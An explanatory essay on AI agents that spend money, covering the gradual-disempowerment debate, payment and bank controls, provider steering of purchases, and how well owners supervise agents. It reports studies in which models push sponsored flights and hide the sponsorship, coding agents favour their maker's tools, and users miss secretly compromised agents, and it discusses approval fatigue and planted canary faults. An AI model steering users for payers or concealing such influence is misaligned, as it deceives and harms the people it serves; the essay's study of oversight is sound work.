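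Having time to respond may not be enough. Climate change has been gradual and extensively measured, and governments have still struggled to agree on who should pay to limit it. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects a similar difficulty with AI because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. The co-author also thinks some leaders would knowingly let AI take over their domain after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Even if Davidson is right about how much time is available, people can use it only if they can see the change.

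### Institutions and the pace of change

Some researchers expect people to have plenty of time to adapt to AI because organisations change slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, tools that changed almost everything, rather than to a separate species.

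Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the gap between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. Productivity didn't rise much until they had rearranged whole factories and retrained workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to spend a growing part of their work controlling AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

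Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Unlike many critics of AI hype, they also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

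They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. If the same gap exists in purchasing, a firm would let an agent reorder hinges long before it let one decide which suppliers to depend on.

Financial regulation moves at about the pace they describe. Cross reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, which take effect a year later. Banks that run payment agents will have to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them, so a bank cannot casually let agents move customers' money.

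Consumers can start using an AI agent much faster than factory owners could install electric motors. Meta launched its shopping agent Muse in the US and Canada in September 2026, and by 21 October people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Downloads don't measure purchases, though, and many people will try such an app once and forget it.

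A slow pace counts more against panic than against the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is gradual by definition. If institutions take 20 years to hand their purchasing to AI, they may need just as long to take it back. Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions a source of stability but say they need serious reform.

### The controls companies are building

Companies spent much of 2026 building and advertising limits on their agents. If owners were giving up control, one might expect them to accept agents with few limits.

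Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, previewed a payment service for AI agents called Bedrock AgentCore payments on 7 May 2026. Developers could set a spending limit for each session (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AWS made the service generally available on 18 August. Developers now set a budget and an expiry time, and the service checks each proposed payment against the budget before signing it, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). AWS had to add this limit because the service supports x402 payments, which carry no mandate.

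In *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, AWS says that the user should own the wallet and the agent should have only permission to spend from it. The payment service, not the agent's code, must record what the agent paid, for whom and under which limits. A web page that tricks the agent therefore cannot raise the budget or erase the record. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that on 1 December AWS also previewed Greenlight, which holds agents to rules that a company writes and the agents cannot change.

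How well a session budget protects an owner depends on how well the developer chose it. With a limit of $5 per session, software that opens 1,000 sessions a day could spend $5,000 daily.

Walmart's Agent Profiles let customers control what an AI agent buys for them. *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (Walmart, 2026) announced the profiles on 21 October 2026, with launch planned within a month. Before profiles, an agent had to sign in as the customer, so the order history did not show which of them had bought what. With a profile, the agent's purchases appear separately. The customer can approve each purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can turn the permissions off at any time. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Walmart did not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month.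 If it applies per order, an agent with a $100 limit could spend about $3,000 a month by ordering once a day.

Card companies are working on similar limits. In October 2026, the payments processor FIS Global publicly advocated virtual cards made for agents, Cross reports. Each card would have a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date. Mastercard has a service for agent purchases called Agent Pay. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and technology chief, told Fortune the same month that even if an agent goes rogue, "you can say no". But Umoh points out in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that an agent could stay within its budget and still book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date.

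Banks have been stricter. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab let outside agents read account information but stop them from moving money, according to Cross. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week.

These controls make it technically easy for a customer, shop, payment service or bank, acting alone, to stop an agent's purchase without the agent's cooperation. Their existence is evidence for the view that AI spending is ordinary delegation, because companies would have little reason to build them if customers had stopped caring about them.

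But companies have given up little by refusing agents so far. Schwab has tens of millions of accounts and blocks fewer than 100 agent logins a week, though it can count only the attempts it catches. A bank would find it harder to refuse agents if a third of its customers relied on them and a rival let them in. Retailers may face that choice sooner. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding how, or whether, to admit agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 while promoting its own shopping tools, The Straits Times reports. If Amazon kept refusing outside agents even as shoppers left for Walmart, that would be much better evidence that companies can keep agents out than a refusal that loses them nothing. The existence of an off switch also doesn't show that owners use it.

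Bank restrictions on AI agents show institutions keeping control of money, which is different from owners keeping it. A Schwab customer who wants an outside agent to move money from her account cannot use one, however carefully she sets its limits. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should decide whether agents get access. In the model, if platforms can exclude agents at will, users and agent companies invest less in automation, because a platform could later block them or demand a share of the gains. If users alone decide, agent companies spend too little on preventing harm to others. Zhang and Xu favour guaranteed access for agents that pass a certification, with requirements such as explicit permission, audit records and the user's right to revoke access. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate any real dispute.

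### Owning without controlling

None of these limits would have kept the wholesaler from becoming unable to run its warehouse without its purchasing agent. Supporters of the benign view argue convincingly that people will probably keep owning the money, but people can still formally own money after losing effective control of it.

Kulveit thinks people could receive income on paper from an AI economy while having very little say in how anyone earns or uses it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to it.

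Davidson expects three things to help people keep control: their wealth, their formal positions of power, and AI that truthfully explains what is in their interests. An owner with money and legal authority can act if she hears early that she is losing control. Davidson guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, all people losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

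Davidson concedes that the argument is much weaker if AI is misaligned. Owners would then be using their wealth and authority through systems that do not represent their interests, and could not trust those systems to warn them. Competition could still push them to hand over more. In his most pessimistic scenario, people have to use superintelligent AI to compete at all, and it gives them a tiny amount of value while diverting more than 99% to its own ends. He finds this coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects AI to do a lot of alignment work before things get that far.

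## The case that control moves to AI providers rather than to AI systems

Most people could lose influence over the economy while a small group gains it. On this view, that group would be the companies that provide AI agents, and the investors and officials closest to those companies.

### Why a few people might keep control

Davidson guesses, without giving a calculation, that if alignment is solved, extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than all people losing power. He gives reasons in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he accepts that most citizens could lose their influence but doesn't see why the same process would go on to ruin the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn them, and that they would be few enough to strike a deal.

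Control can move to AI providers without anyone plotting a coup, if the people at the top let competition continue while everyone else loses out. Wider share ownership would lessen the effect, but one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out in the comments that most people in the US and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

A related argument borrows from economists' work on the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich countries to be badly governed. A government funded by oil can neglect schools because it doesn't depend on educated taxpayers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put the powerful in this position everywhere, since they would no longer need other people's work. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago expects control to go to a few players, mainly the companies that produce the AI, because only very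 wealthy organisations can afford to build it.

This argument supports more than the concentration view. In a note added to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine says many readers mistook inequality between people for the main concern. The essay's main point is that society would have less reason to care about people at all, which is close to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues. Norway is also a well-known exception to the oil comparison. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund.

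In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how AI companies could punish a firm, or even a country, by cutting off software it cannot work without. Carvalho calls this an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says it depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading models.

### How a provider can steer spending

None of these arguments requires agents to spend anything. Agent spending could concentrate control in a more mundane way. Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy an espresso machine for under $150 and leaves the choice to the agent. The provider can influence the purchase at several points:

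1. It sets the defaults. The owner named no shop, so the agent searches the shops that the provider has connected it to.
2. It ranks the sellers. Forty machines fit the request, and the provider's training and instructions affect which one comes first.
3. It sets the terms. Shops that want the agent's business have to accept the provider's rules on fees, data and returns.
4. It can take money from merchants. One shop offers the provider $12 for each sale of a $149 machine, while the seller of an equally good machine at $110 offers nothing.
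5. It can suspend the owner's agent or drop a shop from its listings.

If the agent buys the $149 machine for a million owners, they pay $39 million more than they needed to and the provider earns $12 million. Every purchase is within its mandate, so AP2's checks would pass them all. An owner who reads her statement sees the espresso machine for under $150 that she asked for.

Supermarkets have long sold their best shelf space, and search engines sell the top of the page, but a shopper can still look at the bottom shelf or scroll past the ads. Someone who leaves an AI agent to shop unattended may see only what it bought.

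OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, though Wagman warns that business models change. Some AI products already carry ads. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, reportedly reaching about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly phased out its sponsored follow-up questions. These ads are aimed at people and are not evidence that any provider takes money to change what an agent buys.

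Wagman wants the law to impose a duty of loyalty before that happens. Brokers and financial advisers face a similar conflict when they earn commission, and regulators responded by requiring disclosure and obliging them to act in the client's best interest. For agents, Wagman calls for enforceable standards on whose interests they serve, how companies disclose paid influence, and how an outsider can verify that an agent followed its mandate. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard would accept either a rule that agents must work for their users or a rule that users must understand when they don't. Hubbard rightly treats whom an agent works for as a separate question from alignment, because an agent can do exactly what its provider wants and still cheat its user.

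Providers may object that nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that this would be a reason not to deploy the agents, not a reason to leave them unregulated. That is a fair answer, but most requests are also vague, which can make disloyalty hard to detect. An owner who asks for a good espresso machine hasn't said whether a quieter pump is worth another $39. An honest adviser might choose the more expensive machine for its quieter pump, and a dishonest adviser could give the same reason.

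### Whether agents favour whoever pays

Language models often steer people towards sponsored products even when a company only encourages it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions asked each model to prioritise airlines that paid the company commission, but left the decision to the model. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for certain airlines would not distort the results.

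Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored option to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time and to poorer customers 49% of the time.

In another experiment, customers asked to book with an airline that paid no commission. Models usually brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so checking the flight details would not have exposed the steering. Instructions to serve only the customer worked on many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still recommended the sponsored flight, often more than 90% of the time.

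Customers may be able to protect themselves by adding a short request to their prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried several such requests. The best one, about 30 tokens long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. But the customer has to suspect a problem and know what to ask for, and a provider losing revenue this way could change its own instructions.

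Steering works on people too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested it in two experiments with 2,012 participants choosing eBooks. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), participants chose randomly sponsored books much more often when an AI actively promoted the books in conversation than when they had ordinary sponsored placement in search results. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued its books less, so the AI changed people's choices without clearly leaving them worse off.

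Agents can also direct money to their own provider. A coding agent does this when it writes a program that uses its provider's AI model, because whoever runs the program then pays that provider. *The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 such programming tasks, each run five times. Claude Code chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers described the rival's tools as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

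The researchers then tested the same Claude model without Claude Code's wrapper, the instructions and tools that Anthropic puts around the model. Without the wrapper, the model chose Anthropic's tools only 22% of the time, and 16% when the researchers described OpenAI's as better. Most of the preference therefore came from a layer that Anthropic can rewrite at any time. The preference may not have been deliberate, since the relevant text only covered when to use a tool and included no instruction to prefer Anthropic. It may even suit many users, who already have an Anthropic account.

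*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect from even less text. Researchers told models, truthfully or not, which AI they were, and the models preferred the company behind that AI.

Evidence on whether models favour their own makers is more mixed. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how much models play down controversies about their makers. Grok 4.20 was about six times as partial as GPT-5.5, while Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear partiality. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. None of these results concerns purchases.

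Agents could even weaken a company's influence over shoppers. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's BuyBox algorithm picks one to feature, and it heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that language models given the same kind of choice put more weight on price and ratings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. A marketplace could therefore lose advertising income because of agents but still influence them through its own endorsements.

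*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most of this research uses researcher-written queries and models accessed through programming interfaces, while consumers use finished apps. The findings are good evidence that a provider could steer spending with a paragraph of instructions, but they can't reliably show how often any provider does.

### Who may run a shopping agent

Providers can steer purchases only in shops that admit their agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant shopped through customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even though its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth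 Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to people who access a computer without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court considered the customer to be the one accessing Amazon, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity.

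According to the same ruling, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site (extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026). Under this law, the customer is the one using Amazon, even though the customer does little of the shopping and Perplexity's servers work out where to click.

The court kept its decision narrow and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon is still blocking agents. It blocked Muse after Meta refused to withdraw the agent, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026), and it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, by contrast welcomed Muse, according to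 *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). The kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma bans every agent except its own "AI Sous Chef", Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026).

A retailer as large as Amazon can limit what AI providers control, but this gives the people whose money is being spent little control of their own. A shopper can use Amazon's rankings on Amazon or Meta's agent elsewhere, and either way a large company influences what she sees. Control over spending may be moving to whichever companies stand between buyers and sellers, a position that AI providers and retailers are competing for.

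### Who could change the agents tomorrow

Distinguishing a shift of control to providers from a loss of control by all people requires knowing who could change the agents' behaviour tomorrow, whether the provider's staff still overrule their own systems, and who benefits when agents do something other than what owners want.

Suppose one provider's agents buy groceries for 10 million households that each spend $100 a week, or $1 billion a week in total. Over a year, one supermarket chain's share of this spending rises from 20% to 35%, although its prices and products haven't improved and few households asked for the change.

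Perhaps the chain pays the provider a 2% commission, now worth $7 million a week, and in return an engineer moved the chain's products up the rankings. If a new chief executive cancels the deal, the engineer can undo the change, and the chain's share falls back to about 20% within weeks. In this case, households have lost control over some of their spending to the provider.

Or perhaps nobody chose the change. Training rewarded the agents for completing orders without errors, and the chain's website happens to be the easiest for software to use. The provider earns no commission, and its engineers try to push the chain down the rankings, but the agents keep finding reasons to choose it. The only fix that works makes so many orders fail that the provider abandons it, so in this case the provider has lost control too.

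The 35% share is equally likely whether the provider is in control or nobody is, so its likelihood ratio is 1. An attempt to reverse the change would be much more informative. If the attempt had a 90% chance of succeeding with the provider in control and a 20% chance with nobody in control, success would multiply the odds of provider control by 4.5. Provider control would not help the households unless the provider wanted to reverse the change, but they would at least know whom to regulate or sue.

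There is some evidence that providers can still change course. OpenAI shelved an earlier checkout feature in ChatGPT before launching the Wallet, and Perplexity appears to have given up its sponsored questions. Abandoning them probably cost little. The Claude Code experiment is more direct evidence, because removing the wrapper changed most of the agent's choices at once.

But providers can change what agents buy more easily than they can choose what agents will buy instead. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that agents' choices can shift when a provider upgrades its model, enough that sellers may have to keep adapting their listings. If a provider shifts millions of purchases this way without intending to, it has a lot of influence over what agents buy but less control.

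### Whether providers could stop

Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge of large organisations control them. In his reply to Davidson, he wrote that such a person is often more like the organisation's servant. For instance, a chief executive who gave up profitable commissions might soon lose the job to someone who would bring them back.

Davidson tried to work out how even the leaders could fail to change course. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering truthful AI. Hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree to reverse this. Countries would also need to verify that their rivals' AI complied, but none would let a rival inspect its systems. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he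 had expected, but he thinks power will probably be more concentrated, which would make a deal easier.

Suppose an AI agent costs $10 a month per user to run, and merchants will pay the provider a commission of $8 a month per user to steer purchases their way. A provider that accepts can charge $2 and break even, while one that refuses has to charge $10. Owners can't see the steering, so most of them choose the $2 agent, even if it makes them waste $15 a month on worse purchases. The provider that refused then has to start taking commissions or lose most of its customers. Every owner would be better off with the $10 agent, but no provider can bring that about alone.

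A government can stop the commissions by banning them for all providers at once. Providers would then all have to charge about $10, and none would lose customers to a rival that still took money from merchants. Britain did something similar at the end of 2012, when it banned commissions to financial advisers on new sales of retail investments. So competition may leave each provider unable to give up commissions on its own, while people in government can still end them for all providers.

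Competition strong enough to trap providers should also give owners plenty of other agents to choose from. That doesn't help if owners can compare prices but not loyalty, as is probably true of most people who use shopping agents now. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* suggests public dashboards that compare how agents shop. If owners used them, a provider could win customers by being loyal, so competition would push providers toward loyalty.

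Investment agents would be harder to regulate than shopping agents. A government can set rules for any company that wants to sell to its shoppers, but an investor can move money to a country with looser rules. Governments competing for that money may be as reluctant to act alone as the providers are.

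## Whether owners still stop and overrule their agents

Companies have given owners many ways to stop an agent, but these protect owners only if owners use them when something goes wrong. Two rates might show whether owners do. The override rate is the share of an agent's actions that its owner stops or changes, and the revocation rate is the share of owners who end an agent's authority over some period. If both fell to nearly zero while agents kept making mistakes, owners would still have the right to intervene but would rarely use it.

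No company appears to have published how often owners stop or overrule agents that spend money. The best figures come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot link these actions into sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the conversations, so a Claude model classified what the agents were doing.

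At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

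Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also takes the figures to mean that oversight changes form instead of disappearing.

This is plausible, but interruptions per turn also depend on how much the agent does in a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and each prompt from an expert about 12. If turns grow in the same way as people get used to Claude Code, 100 turns by a new user contain 500 actions and 5 interruptions, while 100 turns by an experienced user contain 1,200 actions and 9 interruptions. Interruptions per action would then have fallen from 1% to 0.75%.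 (The second study rated people's skill at the task, not their time with the tool, so this is only an illustration.)

Many interruptions are not corrections. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent more from the start than people who gave up after 20.

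Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover only one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. For other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes wrongly labelled actions as having human involvement.

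*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford dataset, provides a check from outside Anthropic. It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code, that open-source developers agreed to share. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The override rate is therefore about 5% if only interruptions count, or about 50% if pushback counts too.

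### From code to purchases

Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents, while finance and e-commerce made up only a few percent each. The Decoder reported this under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. One group of agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

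Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, and can usually restore the old version if it doesn't. A buyer whose agent orders hinges may not learn that they are the wrong size until they arrive. Programmers also have time to interrupt a long coding turn, whereas an x402 payment settles in seconds. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Owners will probably also approve fewer purchases one by one as they get used to their agents, but the rise in interruptions seen in coding is less likely to carry over to purchases.

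In the sessions Anthropic studied for its report on expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This split matters more when an agent spends money. A programmer may not care how an agent does the work, but in shopping the "how" includes which shop gets the money.

Americans disputed 158 million card transactions in 2025, up 29% since 2021, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026). These figures do not show how often owners overrule their agents, because they do not separate purchases by agents. They also include "friendly fraud", in which shoppers dispute charges they know to be genuine, so a dispute does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

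Companies are preparing for disputes over agents' purchases without saying how common they are. Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to contest them in November 2026, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* describes a promise by American Express to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. If customers make claims under it, American Express will have one of the first real counts of agents' errors. (The warning in the title, that the systems for handling such disputes are largely missing, comes from a company that sells dispute services.)

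Even a complete count would miss faults that break no rule. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems. For example, if an agent overpays for an espresso machine but stays within its spending limit, its owner has no grounds to dispute the purchase.

### One rate, two kinds of supervision

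A published override rate would still be ambiguous, because it combines three things:

override rate = fault rate × chance of noticing × chance of acting

The fault rate is the share of purchases that go against what the owner wanted. The chance of noticing is the share of those faults that the owner spots, and the chance of acting is the share of spotted faults that the owner stops or changes. Suppose agents at two firms each make 10,000 purchases a year.

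| | Attentive firm | Inattentive firm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty purchases | 2%, or 200 | 10%, or 1,000 |
| Faults noticed | 90%, or 180 | 30%, or 300 |
| Noticed faults acted on | 90%, or 162 | 54%, or 162 |
| Override rate | 1.62% | 1.62% |
| Faults that go through | 38 | 838 |

Each firm overrules its agents 162 times a year, but the inattentive firm lets through 22 times as many faults as the other. Its staff may ignore faults they have noticed because returning a $9 box of hinges takes half an hour.

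A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions per session with Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer mistakes by the agent probably explain part of that drop. Baumann and colleagues report that developers who left almost all the coding to agents kept 65% of what the agents wrote, compared with 56% for developers who shared the work. The code kept by the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line, which suggests that they kept more because they checked it less carefully, not because it was better.

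The equation also leaves out good purchases that owners stop by mistake or because they change their minds. An owner who often changes their mind can have a high override rate even if the agent makes no mistakes.

### Planting known faults

Working out how well people catch faults requires knowing the fault rate, and the easiest way to know it is to plant the faults. A reviewer's colleague could add 100 wrong orders to the year's purchases, such as 40 boxes of hinges where the warehouse needed 4, and cancel any the reviewer misses before the firm pays for them. The attentive firm would stop about 81 of the 100 wrong orders (100 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the inattentive firm about 16 (100 × 0.3 × 0.54).

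The result also gives an estimate of the real fault rate, which is 2% for the attentive firm (1.62% ÷ 0.81) and 10% for the other (1.62% ÷ 0.162). This works only if the planted faults are about as easy to spot as the real ones and each firm's overrides were all responses to faults.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, to test directly whether a reviewer's judgment has slipped. A firm could respond to missed canaries by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

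Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the company ran on programmers. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command, slightly worse than the inattentive firm. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

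The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real owners. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automatic alternative. But independent researchers Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Are You Sure?*. They had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as screening job applicants, with secretly compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed, although 75.3% had said they were confident of perceiving AI risks. Technical experts sometimes did worse because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. People who were aware of a risk often failed to protect themselves, so the chance that someone acts on a risk they notice can also be well below 100%.

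People did much better in a third experiment, which included purchasing tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. With an ordinary approval prompt, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. A full log of what the agent had done raised this to 67.5%, and adding a summary of the consequences raised it to 75.8%. The difference between the log and the summary could be chance, but both were much better than the ordinary prompt. Showing people more also slowed them down and led them to refuse slightly more of the safe requests. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the ordinary prompt.

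Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to check carefully. This may be part of why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. A firm that wants to know how its staff normally behave should therefore plant faults sparingly, and a hundred among 10,000 purchases would probably be few enough.

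### Why people stop looking

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence about attention, since most requests are for harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they apparently still think about what the agent should do, even when they approve each step with little scrutiny.

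An owner of a shopping agent might do the same. Choosing an espresso machine resembles reviewing a plan, so the approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet could work well for that purchase. Approving the three-hundredth order of hinges is much more like approving a command.

Asking people to approve more can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second appears safer, but a tired reviewer may approve the one malicious action in the pile. Some people respond by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would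 do. (Some cases involved both.)

Long runs of approvals can also mislead providers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a company might mistake habit, fatigue or pressure to finish for growing trust. A provider that raised an owner's spending limit after 200 approvals in a row could be rewarding inattention. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which developers use approvals to train the agent and it learns to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

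Unlike fatigue, a loss of skill doesn't pass after a break. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A related habit, which researchers call automation complacency, is checking a usually reliable machine too little. A wholesaler's manager who hasn't bought hinges for three years could read every order carefully and still not know that the price is 30% too high. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills.

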